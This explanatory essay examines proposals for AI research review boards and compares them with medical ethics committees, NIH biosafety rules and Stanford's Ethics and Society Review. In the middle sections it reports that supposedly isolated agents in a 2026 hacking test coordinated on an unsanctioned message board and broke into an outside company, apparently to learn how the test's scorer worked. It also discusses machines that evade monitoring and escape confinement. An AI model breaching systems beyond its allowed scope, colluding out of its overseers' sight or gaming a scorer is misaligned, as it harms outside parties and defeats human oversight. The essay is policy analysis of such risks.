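# Research review boards for AI proposals: how a panel would separate narrow systems from potentially general ones

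## The proposal, its terms and its argument

An AI research review board is a panel of experts that would examine plans for artificial intelligence research before the work begins or receives funding. The panel would decide whether each project is limited to a narrow task or might produce a generally intelligent machine, and it would restrict projects of the second kind. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposed the idea at a conference in Thessaloniki in October 2011, modeling the board on the committees that review medical research.

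The board was a small part of a larger argument. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (Yampolskiy, 2013), the printed version of the talk, gives it one paragraph. The paper mainly attacks "machine ethics", the attempt to build machines that make moral judgements, and calls for an engineering discipline that would make machines safe by design. In 2012 Yampolskiy expanded the paper with Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI that is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The expanded paper, *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, also gives the board one paragraph. Both papers end by advising caution "in the meantime", until the engineering exists, so the board looks like a temporary measure.

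### Narrow AI, general AI and self-improvement

Narrow AI is a system for one domain or a few, which needs redesign or retraining to work in another. Yampolskiy's examples, which he and Fox kept, are mail sorting and spellchecking, and he calls such research "certainly ethical". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that performs at or above human level across a wide range of domains, including new ones. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), a later survey by Kaj Sotala of MIRI and Yampolskiy, gives chess and arithmetic as typical narrow domains. They add in a footnote that they use a two-way split only for simplicity and do not assume that the real difference is so clean. A board that must put every proposal on one side or the other cannot treat the split as just a simplification.

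Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which do the same in turn. Yampolskiy and Fox take the idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, because that is an intellectual activity too. They argue that the process could start once engineers have brought a system to about the human level. The system would then continue the engineers' work on its own software and add hardware.

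This could look modest for a long time. Sotala and Yampolskiy explain why with a relation similar to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Suppose that people do a share *h* of the work of AI development and machines do the rest *a* times as fast as people would. Development then runs at 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*a*) times its old speed, and it cannot exceed 1/*h* times that speed however fast the machines are. The limit is a doubling if people do half the work and a hundredfold increase if they do one per cent. (Sotala and Yampolskiy put the step from half to one per cent at ninety-nine times, but the formula gives fifty; ninety-nine is the gain over work without machines.) Either way, an observer could learn little from years of modest speed-up about what happens once people no longer contribute.

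### Two wordings

The proposal exists in two versions that differ more than their shared phrasing suggests.

| | Yampolskiy, 2011 | Yampolskiy and Fox, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Experts in AI | Experts in AI with training in the ethical questions that advanced AI raises |
| Question for the board | Limited-domain system, or possible route to "full blown" AGI? | Narrow AI, or possible route to "full, flexible" AGI? |
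| Research to restrict | Whatever could lead to "uncontrolled" general intelligence | Everything in the AGI class |
| Measures | No funding, or a partial or complete ban | Supervision, funding limits, or a partial or complete ban |
| Safety research | An exception "may be made" | Encouragement, unless the risks are out of proportion to the benefits |
| Moral verdict on AGI research | Unethical | Unethical without careful safety design in advance |

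The word "uncontrolled", which appears only in the 2011 wording, makes the largest difference. A board following that wording would have to decide both whether a project could produce general intelligence and whether anyone would control the result. It could in principle clear an AGI project with a convincing plan for control. Under the 2012 wording, generality alone is enough for restriction, and a plan for control can only affect how severe the restriction is. That may be why supervision, the mildest measure, first appears in 2012.

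The change probably reflects a disagreement about whether control is possible at all. Yampolskiy and Fox hoped for machines with human-friendly values that they would provably keep through every round of self-improvement, and careful safety design only excuses a project if such design can work. Yampolskiy on his own was more pessimistic. In a 2013 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, he held that fully autonomous machines "can never be safe". *Is Artificial Superintelligence Research Ethical?* (Yampolskiy 2013) returned to the 2011 wording almost word for word, including "uncontrolled". Given his view of autonomous machines, nearly every AGI project would count as uncontrolled, so the qualifier barely narrows the proposal.

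Neither version covers who appoints the board, what a proposal must contain, or whether a company that pays for its own research has to submit one. In *Regulation and AI Risk*, a short overview of the debate, Sotala, Niremetal and Maxwell complain that several authors have called for regulation of AI research but been vague on the details, and they give the board as their first example.

### The argument in five premises

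Yampolskiy and Fox do not set out their case step by step. It seems to need five premises:

1. General AI without prior safety design could end human life.
2. A society may restrict research that endangers people outside it.
3. A panel of experts can recognise such research from a written proposal.
4. Restricting that research lowers the danger.
5. The panel can let safety research through without letting the danger back in.

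The case for the board depends on all five. If the danger is real but no panel can recognise it in a proposal, the argument supports a blunter measure, perhaps a general halt, rather than the review of individual proposals.

Yampolskiy and Fox support some of their premises much more than others. They argue for the danger at length. To defend the right to restrict research, they cite limits on human and animal experiments, and moratoria on weapons of mass destruction. As evidence that restriction works, they cite medical review boards and the recombinant DNA rules that biologists drew up at Asilomar in 1975. They give no argument that experts can identify dangerous research by reading a proposal. Their only examples are mail sorting and spellchecking, which are easy to classify. They state a wish and a condition about safety research.

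Their second ground for restriction, separate from extinction, is that a general system might itself suffer. In the 2011 paper Yampolskiy wrote that an AGI might have a consciousness comparable to a human's, which would make "any experiments with AGI" unethical. On the next page he denied robots any rights because "machines can't feel pain", adding that designers could at least build them to feel nothing. Yampolskiy and Fox resolved this inconsistency in 2012 by making the worry depend on design. They argued that a system modelled on the human mind might be able to feel physical or mental pain, and that a variety of experiments on it would then be wrong. They concluded that people should build machines without that capacity.

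The repaired version is more plausible, but it no longer supports the board as proposed. If suffering comes from resemblance to the human mind, a panel should assess a system's architecture rather than the range of its abilities, and some general systems would pass. The concern about suffering is also hard to reconcile with special treatment for safety research, because testing controls on a machine that can suffer could itself make it suffer. The case for sorting projects by generality therefore has to rest on the danger to people.

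### Could general AI end human life?

Yampolskiy and Fox argue that a machine at roughly the human level would try to become more intelligent, because more intelligence helps achieve almost any aim. Physical law allows intelligence far above the human level. High intelligence would not make the machine care about people, because theoretical models specify maximally intelligent agents for every possible reward function, and only a tiny fraction of possible goals favour human welfare. The machine would not come to adopt better goals either, since changing a goal would make it less likely to achieve the original one. People need matter and energy to live, and a much more capable machine with other goals would find uses for both. Threats and rewards would not restrain it, because it could evade monitoring and would need nothing that people could offer.

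The risk they describe is thus extinction as a side effect. In 2011 Yampolskiy had also relied on a slower scenario. He quoted the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, on people who leave more and more decisions to machines until they can no longer switch them off. Yampolskiy and Fox quote the same passage but disagree with it, arguing that a desire to dominate is an evolved trait of animals. Sotala and Yampolskiy later gave a better argument for the slower scenario, one that doesn't require AI to improve itself. Firms replace workers with machines wherever that is cheaper, AGI would make it cheaper nearly everywhere, and each replacement takes some influence away from humans.

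All of this reasoning is based on concepts and economic theory, without experiments. It does not justify the strongest claim in the 2012 paper, that machines not designed for human welfare "will come to destroy humanity". But the case for a review board does not require that certainty, because a non-negligible chance of everyone dying is a reason for precaution.

Sceptics mostly reply that the danger is too conjectural and remote to act on. A 2009 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts such objections into six groups and quotes one from Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who says that every doomsday scenario depends on a long chain of ifs and won't happen if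 any one of them fails.

Shermer is right about the structure of the argument, but for most such chains I think he is too quick about the result. Five independent links with a probability of 80 per cent each have a combined probability of about 33 per cent, which nobody would accept as a risk of extinction. The chain is reassuring only if some of its links are very improbable, and that has to be shown link by link. Yampolskiy answers that there are countless routes to a dangerous AI, including deliberate malice, so blocking one achieves little. This helps him less than he supposes, because most of the routes share two links: a system capable enough to overpower human resistance, and goals that leave people out. A good argument against either would close many routes at once.

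Some sceptics attack a particular step in the argument. The computer scientist Drew McDermott points out that there are no good examples of algorithms that anyone could improve indefinitely, and the physicist David Deutsch holds that human minds are already universal reasoners, which a computer could only speed up. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that a machine need not be qualitatively cleverer than people to be dangerous, because it could copy itself, think faster and coordinate better with its copies. That seems a fair answer to Deutsch, who accepts that a computer could think faster, though it makes the intelligence explosion less dramatic.

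Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that experts disagree so widely about when AGI will arrive that nobody should be confident it is near or far. They compare it to an asteroid impact. Even on a high estimate of one civilisation-threatening impact per hundred thousand years, the chance of one in the next century is around 0.1 per cent, yet people still think asteroid defence is worth studying. They thought AGI within a century was considerably more likely. The comparison is a good argument for studying the problem but a weaker one for restricting research, because an asteroid survey takes nothing away from anybody, while a board that stops a project also prevents any good it would have done.

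Yampolskiy conceded in 2021 that the evidence about future superintelligent systems is weaker than the evidence about existing ones, because nobody can test a system that does not exist. Incidents reported in the summer of 2026 narrowed that gap a little. METR, a research group that evaluates AI agents, reported in August that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

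Sotala and Yampolskiy had expected systems with ordinary goals and no ill will to break into other machines. Existing systems have now done so in pursuit of a test score. The first step in the argument for extinction, from an indifferent goal to harm for outsiders, therefore has firmer support than it had in 2012 and no longer rests on theory alone. It is also harder to dismiss the whole subject as a matter for the distant future. The incidents don't support the later steps, and extinction remains an inference. Nobody died, no system redesigned itself out of human reach, and OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it had traced the attack to them. The agents were also taking part in hacking tests, so an attack on the wrong target is less surprising than it would be from a scheduling assistant.

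MIRI still holds a strong form of the premise. Its *Summary* (2026) of its policy research describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but one. In that one, humanity builds an "off switch", meaning the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, and then probably uses it for a long halt. This is hardly independent support, since Fox and Sotala were both affiliated with MIRI. A long halt on frontier development is also a different remedy from a panel that sorts projects.

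### Regulation in the 2015 survey

Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss two proposals similar to the review board. The American judge Richard Posner suggested a federal board that would assess research in dangerous areas and forbid any project that posed an undue risk to human survival. Grant Wilson drafted what they call possibly the most detailed proposal, a treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether a line of research gave a "reasonable level of concern". If it did, states would have to regulate it or even prohibit it temporarily. Review boards could also serve the wider aim of making progress on safety faster than progress on capability.

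They acknowledge several obstacles. A single country that stayed outside could undo the whole arrangement, and the countries outside would have military and economic reasons to hurry. Researchers who consider the rules a nuisance might follow only the letter of them. AGI research is easier to hide than a nuclear programme, although they think that cutting-edge work may need investments large enough to notice. They also report the view of Ben Goertzel, an AGI developer, and Joel Pitt that there is no clear division between narrow AI and AGI and that attempts to set criteria for one have failed. This objection matters because the board's central task is to distinguish the two.

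Even so, they count regulation among the promising medium-term responses, together with merging humans with machines, confining AGI, building systems that only answer questions, and giving systems motivational weaknesses that make them easier to control. They note that states have brought many technologies under international regulation, and they think an arms race to build AGI would be one of the worst possible outcomes, worth trying to avoid even if effective rules are unlikely. They expect that regulation won't solve the problem but might reduce the risk somewhat while researchers learn to guarantee the safety of machines that act freely. For the long term, they put their hopes in machines that learn human values or have human-like architectures.

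Sotala and Yampolskiy support regulation in general, and they say that the most effective approach "remains unclear". Yampolskiy was also judging a group of proposals that included his own. In the survey, they reject "relinquishment", giving up AGI development altogether, as not viable, because no society has ever permanently given up such a general, multi-use technology. This is a further difficulty for the board, because the severest measure open to it in both versions, a complete ban on every potentially general project, would be much the same as relinquishment.

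## Medical ethics committees and biosafety committees as models

Yampolskiy and Fox modeled their board on medical review and cited the recombinant DNA rules as a second precedent. A medical ethics committee protects the people a researcher studies, while a biosafety committee protects laboratory staff and the public from whatever an experiment might release. The AI proposal has more in common with biosafety review.

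### How an institutional review board works

The US form of the medical ethics committee, the institutional review board (IRB), arose in response to abuses. In the best-known case, the US Public Health Service observed several hundred Black men with syphilis in Alabama from 1932 to 1972, misled them about their illness, and withheld penicillin long after it became the standard cure. Press reports ended the study, and in 1974 Congress required institutions with federal health grants to set up review boards.

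Many federal agencies share one set of rules for these boards, which is why people call it the Common Rule. The health department's version, *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers research that involves a "human subject" and that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates. A human subject is a living person from whom the investigator obtains information or tissue through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information or tissue the investigator uses.

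The investigator submits a research proposal, any accompanying scientific evaluation, and a sample consent form. A federally funded study may not start until the institution has certified to the agency that an IRB approved it.

The board needs at least five members. It must include at least one scientist, one non-scientist, and one person with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest may supply information but may take no other part in the review. Outside experts may advise but not vote.

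How much scrutiny a study gets depends on its risk:

- **Exempt.** Eight categories of research fall outside most of the rules. They include ordinary classroom research, many surveys and interviews, taste tests of wholesome food, and brief harmless experiments such as solving puzzles under noise. Some of them still need a limited check of privacy or consent.
- **Expedited.** The chair or an experienced member may review a study alone if it appears on a published list and involves no more than "minimal risk", meaning no more than people meet in daily life or in routine examinations. Minor changes to approved studies can take the same route.
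- **Full.** Everything else goes to a meeting with a majority of the members present, including a non-scientist. Approval takes a majority of those present.

The board can approve a study only if it finds that the risks to subjects are as low as sound design allows and are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge to be gained. The investigator must select subjects fairly, seek and document informed consent, monitor the data for safety where appropriate, and protect privacy. Children, prisoners and others vulnerable to pressure need extra safeguards.

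The board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and let the investigator respond. The institution's officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has rejected. The board reviews riskier studies again at least once a year, and it may suspend them if they break its conditions or cause unexpected serious harm. Yampolskiy and Fox concede that IRBs have "limited formal enforcement power", which slightly understates their authority, since an IRB's refusal is formally final within the institution.

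In the expedited track, a single reviewer may approve a study, but only the full board may refuse it. This protects researchers from a hasty refusal. If a wrongly approved project could kill everyone, an AI board would have reason to be at least as careful about approvals.

### Where the medical comparison fails

An IRB's work depends on identifiable human subjects. Most AI research has none, so a team that trains a model without studying people or their private data has nothing to submit to an IRB, however dangerous the model might be. The danger that Yampolskiy and Fox describe falls on everyone alive. Researchers cannot ask eight billion people for consent, and none of them could withdraw from the experiment. An AI review board would therefore drop the IRB criteria of consent, fair selection and privacy, and would only weigh risks against benefits.

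The Common Rule limits that weighing in a way that is important to the analogy. Under section 46.111(a)(2), an IRB should not count among the risks the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. A July 2026 copy of the eCFR, the government's online edition of the federal code, has the same sentence in Title 28, which covers the Justice Department.

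Suppose researchers ask volunteers to converse with a program to test a new training method. An IRB would look at the consent form, the storage of the conversations and any distress to the volunteers. It would not consider whether the method might be a missing step towards general AI, because that danger arises only when somebody applies the result. It would, however, count the importance of the knowledge in the study's favour. An AI board that copied this rule would credit a project with the value of a breakthrough but ignore its danger.

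Some dangers of AI research are more immediate. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they harmed a company that had no part in the test, and they did so while the test was running. The exclusion of long-range effects would not apply to such a case. An IRB must have procedures for reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks to "subjects or others", but the criteria for approving a study in advance mention only risks to subjects, so the risk to an outside company would not have been a ground for refusal.

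The regulation gives no reason for the exclusion. One plausible reason is that a committee free to speculate about what society will do with a finding could block almost any research it disliked. That worry would also apply to an AI board, because such speculation would be its main task. The exclusion could also reflect a division of labour in which legislators and funding agencies handle long-range effects, so it does not prove that a panel could never judge them.

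IRBs give the argument much less support than Yampolskiy and Fox hoped. They claim that these boards "have proven able to regulate experimental practices", but cite nothing for it. Even if this is true, it concerns how researchers treat their subjects. It doesn't show that experts can foresee where a proposal's results will lead, so it is no evidence for the argument's third premise, that a panel can recognise dangerous research from a written proposal. IRBs do offer an AI board a usable procedure, with outside members, conflict-of-interest rules, written reasons and repeated review.

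### From the 1974 moratorium to the NIH Guidelines

The recombinant DNA rules are a closer match because they concern danger to outsiders. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues to hold off on some of these experiments, such as giving bacteria new toxin genes or inserting DNA from tumour viruses. The voluntary pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk, and that a few kinds of experiment should wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned this approach into formal Guidelines in 1976.

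The Guidelines separate the hazard of an organism from the precautions for an experiment. The current edition (NIH, 2024) sorts biological agents into four risk groups, from group 1, which do not cause disease in healthy adults, to group 4, which are likely to cause serious or lethal disease that usually cannot be prevented or treated. The investigator starts from the agent's group, considers what the experiment will do with the agent, and proposes one of four containment levels, which run from ordinary laboratory practice to the strictest isolation. The level often matches the group number, but it does not have to. For example, dengue virus is in group 2 and researchers may culture it at level 2, but NIH recommends a higher level for injecting it into animals.

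The type of experiment then determines who must approve it. The table lists the six categories from strictest to lightest. The rodent and laboratory *E. coli* examples come from *NIH section III designations*, a University of Richmond guide for its own researchers.

| Category | Who must act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| III-A | NIH Director and local committee approve, after at least 15 days of public comment | Giving a microbe a drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally, if this could weaken control of a disease |
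| III-B | NIH's science policy office and local committee approve | Cloning the gene for an extremely potent toxin, such as botulinum toxin |
| III-C | Local committee approves, alongside any other regulators | Transferring recombinant DNA into human patients |
| III-D | Local committee approves | Work with agents of risk groups 2 to 4; cultures of more than 10 litres |
| III-E | Researcher notifies local committee when starting | Creating genetically modified rodents that need only the lowest containment |
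| III-F | Nobody, under the Guidelines | Most work with a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* |

The local committee, called the institutional biosafety committee, checks the investigator's risk assessment and the containment level for every experiment in the first four categories. If it cannot tell whether an experiment belongs in the strictest category, it can ask NIH to decide. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) advises researchers who are unsure which category their work belongs in to register it.

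An AI board could learn more from biosafety committees, which work with six categories of experiment, than from the IRB. Yampolskiy and Fox gave their board a range of measures but sorted projects into only two classes. With six categories, a board can move a doubtful experiment up one step without treating it like the worst case.

An institution that takes NIH money for recombinant DNA research must apply the NIH Guidelines to all such research on its premises, whoever pays for it. If it doesn't, NIH can suspend or end its grants or require advance approval of its projects. Companies without NIH support may follow the Guidelines voluntarily. This reliance on funding is a serious limitation for AI, because the largest developers pay for their own research and have no comparable grants to lose.

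### The national committee and the 2026 draft

For decades, a national panel, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, reviewed some research in addition to the local committees. According to MIT's *NIH Guidelines Cheat Sheet* (2013), it reviewed experiments in the strictest category before the NIH Director decided on them, and gene transfer into patients before the first patient could enrol. NIH (2018) proposed removing the committee from the Guidelines for both gene transfer and biosafety, and the change took effect in April 2019. The committee stopped reviewing individual experiments and, under a new name, was given the general task of advising on emerging biotechnologies.

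NIH could give up this layer of review because the NIH Director, the local committees and the drug regulator still had to approve the work, and because scientists had four decades of experience with recombinant DNA. An AI board's early experience could be a poor guide to whether it can relax its own review if the danger appears only above some level of ability. A long run of harmless experiments with weaker systems would then be little evidence about the first system that can operate without people.

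NIH now wants to replace the Guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August with comments due by 19 October, contains a draft that would extend review from recombinant DNA to biohazards in general, including natural pathogens. The draft would require at least two committee members from outside the institution and limit each approval to three years. Institutions would also have to post minutes and incident reports on public websites. NIH's (2026) table comparing the draft with the current rules notes that a single member or a subgroup could approve several classes of low-risk work, which the Guidelines do not allow. In slides from June, NIH (2026) scheduled the final policy for autumn 2026.

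After fifty years, regulators are still changing which research they review. They are adding natural pathogens, removing genetically modified plants, and shifting attention from routine work to the riskiest. An AI board would also need a way to revise its categories, probably much more often, and neither version of Yampolskiy's proposal provides one.

### Did scientists keep to the Asilomar rules?

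Yampolskiy and Fox write that scientists have "largely adhered" to the Asilomar guidelines in the decades since, despite the temptation to gain an edge by breaking them. This is their main evidence that restriction works, but it is weak because the only source they cite is the conference's summary statement, written in 1975 before anyone could have followed or broken the guidelines.

The claim also treats the Asilomar rules as if they had never changed. They were voluntary for little more than a year before NIH made funding depend on following its own rules, so scientists may have complied after that as much to keep their grants as out of conscience. The prohibitions also loosened. Yampolskiy and Fox cite cloning pathogens as an example of what Asilomar forbade, but scientists can now clone DNA from even a group 4 agent into harmless bacteria within the rules, if a local committee approves.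 NIH's record of its actions on experiments in the strictest category fills an appendix of about twenty pages.

Breaches did occur. In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval, and NIH later withdrew part of his funding. The case is evidence of enforcement as well as of a breach, but it doesn't show how common violations were. Measuring that would require inspection records or a count of experiments that went ahead without approval. Institutions already have to report significant violations to NIH, so some of the data should exist.

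My guess is that the claim is roughly right for the experiments that mattered most, but it would not transfer easily to AI. Complying was easy for most biologists because they could usually do the experiment they wanted in a suitable laboratory with a weakened strain, and the original pause lasted only months. If an AI board banned a project, the developer would have no safer laboratory to move to and no date on which to resume.

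### Why biological experiments are easier to sort

NIH calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process", but biologists start with a list that sorts known organisms into risk groups. The groups are based on how the organisms affect people, which doctors have observed over many years. A reviewer can look up the risk group for yellow fever virus without guessing the investigator's intentions or what the field will discover next.

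AI research has no such list of methods. The same learning technique may produce a spellchecker or a general assistant, depending on the data and scale. Trained models would be easier to list, since evaluators can test what they do. A project that modified a listed model could then begin in that model's class, much as a modified virus begins in the class of its parent. This would help with the many projects that build on existing systems, but not with new architectures or training methods, and a first step to general AI might well come from one of those.

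Biologists face a version of this problem when an organism combines genetic sequences from several sources, because it may have no obvious parent. The Guidelines advise reviewers to consider the highest risk group among the sources, to assume at first that every sequence will work as it did in its original host, and to remember that the combination may be more dangerous than any part. They also don't presume that an agent is harmless because it isn't on the list. The 2026 draft keeps that rule and adds a stricter one, under which a local committee could not approve work on a novel agent with no assigned level until NIH had set one. These rules are sensible when hard cases are occasional, but an AI board would face them routinely, because the projects it most needs to catch have no precedent. If every novel project had to go to a higher authority, that authority would soon be reviewing most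 of the field's ambitious research.

Biology's other advantage is containment. Air filters, sealed cabinets and strains that cannot survive outside the laboratory make dangerous experiments reasonably safe, so a biosafety committee rarely has to choose between simply allowing an experiment and banning it. A virus may leak, but it does not try to escape. The AI counterpart is confinement, which means running a system on sealed hardware and strictly controlling what goes in and out. In the same paper, Yampolskiy and Fox suggest that trained experts should also review each question put to a confined system. They think this could reduce the risk while a system remains below human level. Above that level they regard confinement as a stopgap, since a more intelligent system could find a way around the controls. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated, which suggests that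 engineers can fail to confine systems well before they exceed human level.

Biosafety rules also define when research begins. NIH defines the "initiation" of research as the moment when recombinant molecules enter a cell, organism or virus, so researchers know the deadline for approval. The start of a large training run might serve the same purpose in AI, but much of the research that leads to such a run consists of ideas, mathematics and small trials, which have no comparable moment.

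Finally, containment applies to organisms and can't stop knowledge from spreading once a laboratory has published a method. The Guidelines are mostly about handling materials safely, so governments that worry about the results of biological research have had to add other rules. According to the *Washington Update*, a newsletter of FASEB, a federation of US biology societies, a new federal policy covers dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more harmful. It requires researchers and institutions to attest that a proposal falls outside the policy's definition of such research, and it places federal oversight with an independent review board. That board's task is closer than an IRB's to the one Yampolskiy and Fox had in mind, and it also depends on a definition of the dangerous class.

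## How a review board for AI research could be set up

In *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019), Sara Jordan, a scholar of public administration at Virginia Tech, describes in some detail who would sit on an AI review board, what researchers would have to submit and how members would grade a project's risk. She cites Yampolskiy and Fox among many authors who had called for review without designing a board.

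### Jordan's committees

Jordan would give each research institution its own committee and put a federal committee above them for the riskiest projects. She doubts that a single national commission could handle the number and range of projects, though it would make it clearer who was responsible for a mistake. Congress would have to authorise the federal committee, which she models on the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. The advisory committee had stopped reviewing individual experiments six months before she published her design.

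Each local committee would have at least seven human members, who would bring expertise in designing and programming AI. At least one would come from outside the institution. Jordan specifies human members because AI systems are meant to take part eventually. At first a person would speak for them, as veterinarians do for laboratory animals, and sufficiently autonomous systems could later represent themselves. This would suit a committee worried about machines that suffer, which was Yampolskiy and Fox's secondary concern. It fits their main concern badly, because a panel meant to keep general AI under control should hardly give such a system a part in its decisions.

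Applicants would name the research team and its expertise, and describe the systems they plan to build, anybody who will interact with those systems, the expected risks and benefits, and the project's length and location. They would also have to cover network access, cybersecurity, ties to industry, publication plans, and "dual use", meaning the possibility that somebody uses the results for military or other harmful purposes. The question about network access is a good one because it is the closest AI equivalent to asking a biologist about containment. But applicants would not have to state how much computing power they need or how broad the system's abilities might be, so a board looking for potentially general projects would have to add those questions.

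### Risk groups and levels of review

Jordan adapts the four risk groups of biosafety review to AI:

- **Group 1** poses no threat to the welfare or decision-making of people or animals. Her example is a program that adjusts a game to the player.
- **Group 2** could interfere with them to a limited extent if nobody takes precautions in time. Autocorrect belongs here because it may weaken people's grasp of spelling and grammar, and so do diagnostic programs that leave doctors less able to diagnose without them.
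- **Group 3** could interfere significantly, including with people's sense of who they are, so developers should work on countermeasures at the same time. Her example is a machine that bonds emotionally with its owner, as in the film *A.I.*
- **Group 4** could do irreparable damage for which countermeasures are a long way off. Jordan names superintelligent systems that could escape human control once somebody lets them copy themselves.

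Jordan ranks projects by harm to human decision-making and welfare, not by generality. Yampolskiy treats the spellchecker as a standard example of harmless narrow AI, but Jordan puts its close relative, autocorrect, in group 2, where even early tests need approval. A program that learned to play any game without instructions would probably start in group 1, because games don't threaten anyone's welfare, yet its learning method might be an important step towards general AI. Rankings by harm and by generality agree only at the top, where a superintelligent system is both extremely general and extremely dangerous.

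Jordan then ties the groups to six levels of review, which she adapts from the NIH Guidelines:

| Level of review | AI risk groups | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Local and federal review | 3 and 4 | Deploying a system that lacks reliable off switches |
| Local review, with federal advice on containment | 3 | Releasing a self-correcting system on a loosely controlled network; testing off switches in mature systems |
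| Approval by local committee and human or animal research committee, with federal advice | 2 and 3 | Pilot studies of adaptive algorithms with volunteers |
| Local approval | 2 | First tests of a learning algorithm, without people or animals |
| Notice to local committee | 1 | Reverse engineering an existing system in a laboratory |
| Exempt | None named | Teaching demonstrations; buying a commercial system to study it |

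Group 3 appears at three of the six levels. This is not necessarily a mistake, since the type of experiment also helps determine who must approve it in biosafety. Jordan's examples suggest that the level of review here depends partly on the setting, with a pilot study with volunteers getting lighter review than a release on an open network. But she doesn't state this as a rule, and her top level covers groups 3 and 4 without an explicit condition. If belonging to group 3 is enough to put a project at the top level, the group's two lower entries serve no purpose. If the top level is only for systems without reliable off switches, a group 4 project with reliable off switches falls under no level. A committee could fix this with a grid of risk groups and types of experiment.

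Other gaps would be harder to close. The examples are mostly releases, tests with people and small trials, and none is a large training run, in which a model might acquire dangerous abilities before anybody deploys it. Safety researchers who test off switches in mature systems would face heavier review than somebody trying a new learning algorithm in isolation. The exemption for buying a commercial system to study it is also outdated, because commercial systems now include some of the most capable in the world.

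Jordan's committee would also not review basic research that is "only provisionally related to AI in a hypothetical future". This keeps the workload manageable and spares researchers from having to answer for remote speculation, but it also excludes some of the research that Yampolskiy and Fox want their board to examine. Some of the work that leads to a group 4 system might well begin as a theory of learning or an untried architecture. Jordan's committee could decline to review that work as too speculative, and not see the project until somebody had a system to test.

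### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review has reviewed AI proposals since 2020 for the wider social risks that IRBs leave out. Researchers have to take part because the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) releases no grant until the project has been through the review. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes its first year.

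Applicants attach a short statement to their grant proposal. They describe the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and how they will address them. HAI first uses merit to choose the proposals it wants to fund. At least two members of a faculty panel then read each one and score their concern from 1 to 5. One reader comes from the proposal's broad field and another brings a different perspective. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects and decides which applicants must reply to its comments, which can take several rounds. The panel then recommends for or against funding, and HAI makes the final decision.

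Early applicants often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers required them to describe countermeasures as well. An AI board would face a worse version of this problem, because applicants who persuaded it that their project was narrow would avoid restrictions entirely.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. Applicants for all six large grants and ten of the small ones had to reply to comments. The panel eventually supported every project, although at least one member had wanted to veto several. By November 2024 it had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, according to a letter from the review's organisers to the National Science Foundation (Stanford HAI, 2024). The review was still running in the summer of 2026. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* required a one-page statement with proposals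 due on 18 August and listed the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria.

The panel's concerns were mostly social. Among the 35 small projects, members most often raised harm to particular groups (11 projects), followed by dual use and the involvement of affected people in the design (eight each). In the 2024 letter, the most common risks were bias (80 per cent of HAI projects), deliberate misuse (61 per cent) and worsening inequality (60 per cent). Loss of control over a system and progress towards general AI appear in neither list. The proposals may have posed no such risks, since many were for tools such as tutoring software and diagnostic aids. Either way, the Stanford record contains no evidence that a panel can recognise a potentially general project.

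In one case, the review process revealed a serious danger. A team wanted to predict the toxicity of new chemicals. While working through the examples on the form, the researchers realised that somebody could use their tool to design poisons. The panel pressed them for stronger safeguards, and they consulted policymakers and industry but found the existing guidance inadequate. The organisers then began to develop a framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine. This is encouraging for a review board, but the danger was unusually easy to see in a proposal because predicting toxicity is so close to designing toxins.

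The Stanford method may also suit narrow systems better than general ones. Stanford HAI explains that reviewers do better to examine a technology in the setting where people will use it, such as a clinic or a classroom, than on its own, but a general system has no single setting. Stanford's 2026 call, which offers grants of up to $75,000, gives preference to work inspired by "the depth and versatility of human intelligence", including new learning methods. Yampolskiy and Fox would want their board to examine such proposals very closely.

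### What the Stanford survey can show

Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey after the first year. Fifty-eight per cent said the review had influenced the design of their project. All were willing to go through it again, though 37 per cent of those who had not had to reply to the panel would do so only if the funder required it. The influence appeared more modest in interviews, where four of 16 interviewees could name a concrete change they had made. One of the four was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Six others expected effects later because their work was at an early stage.

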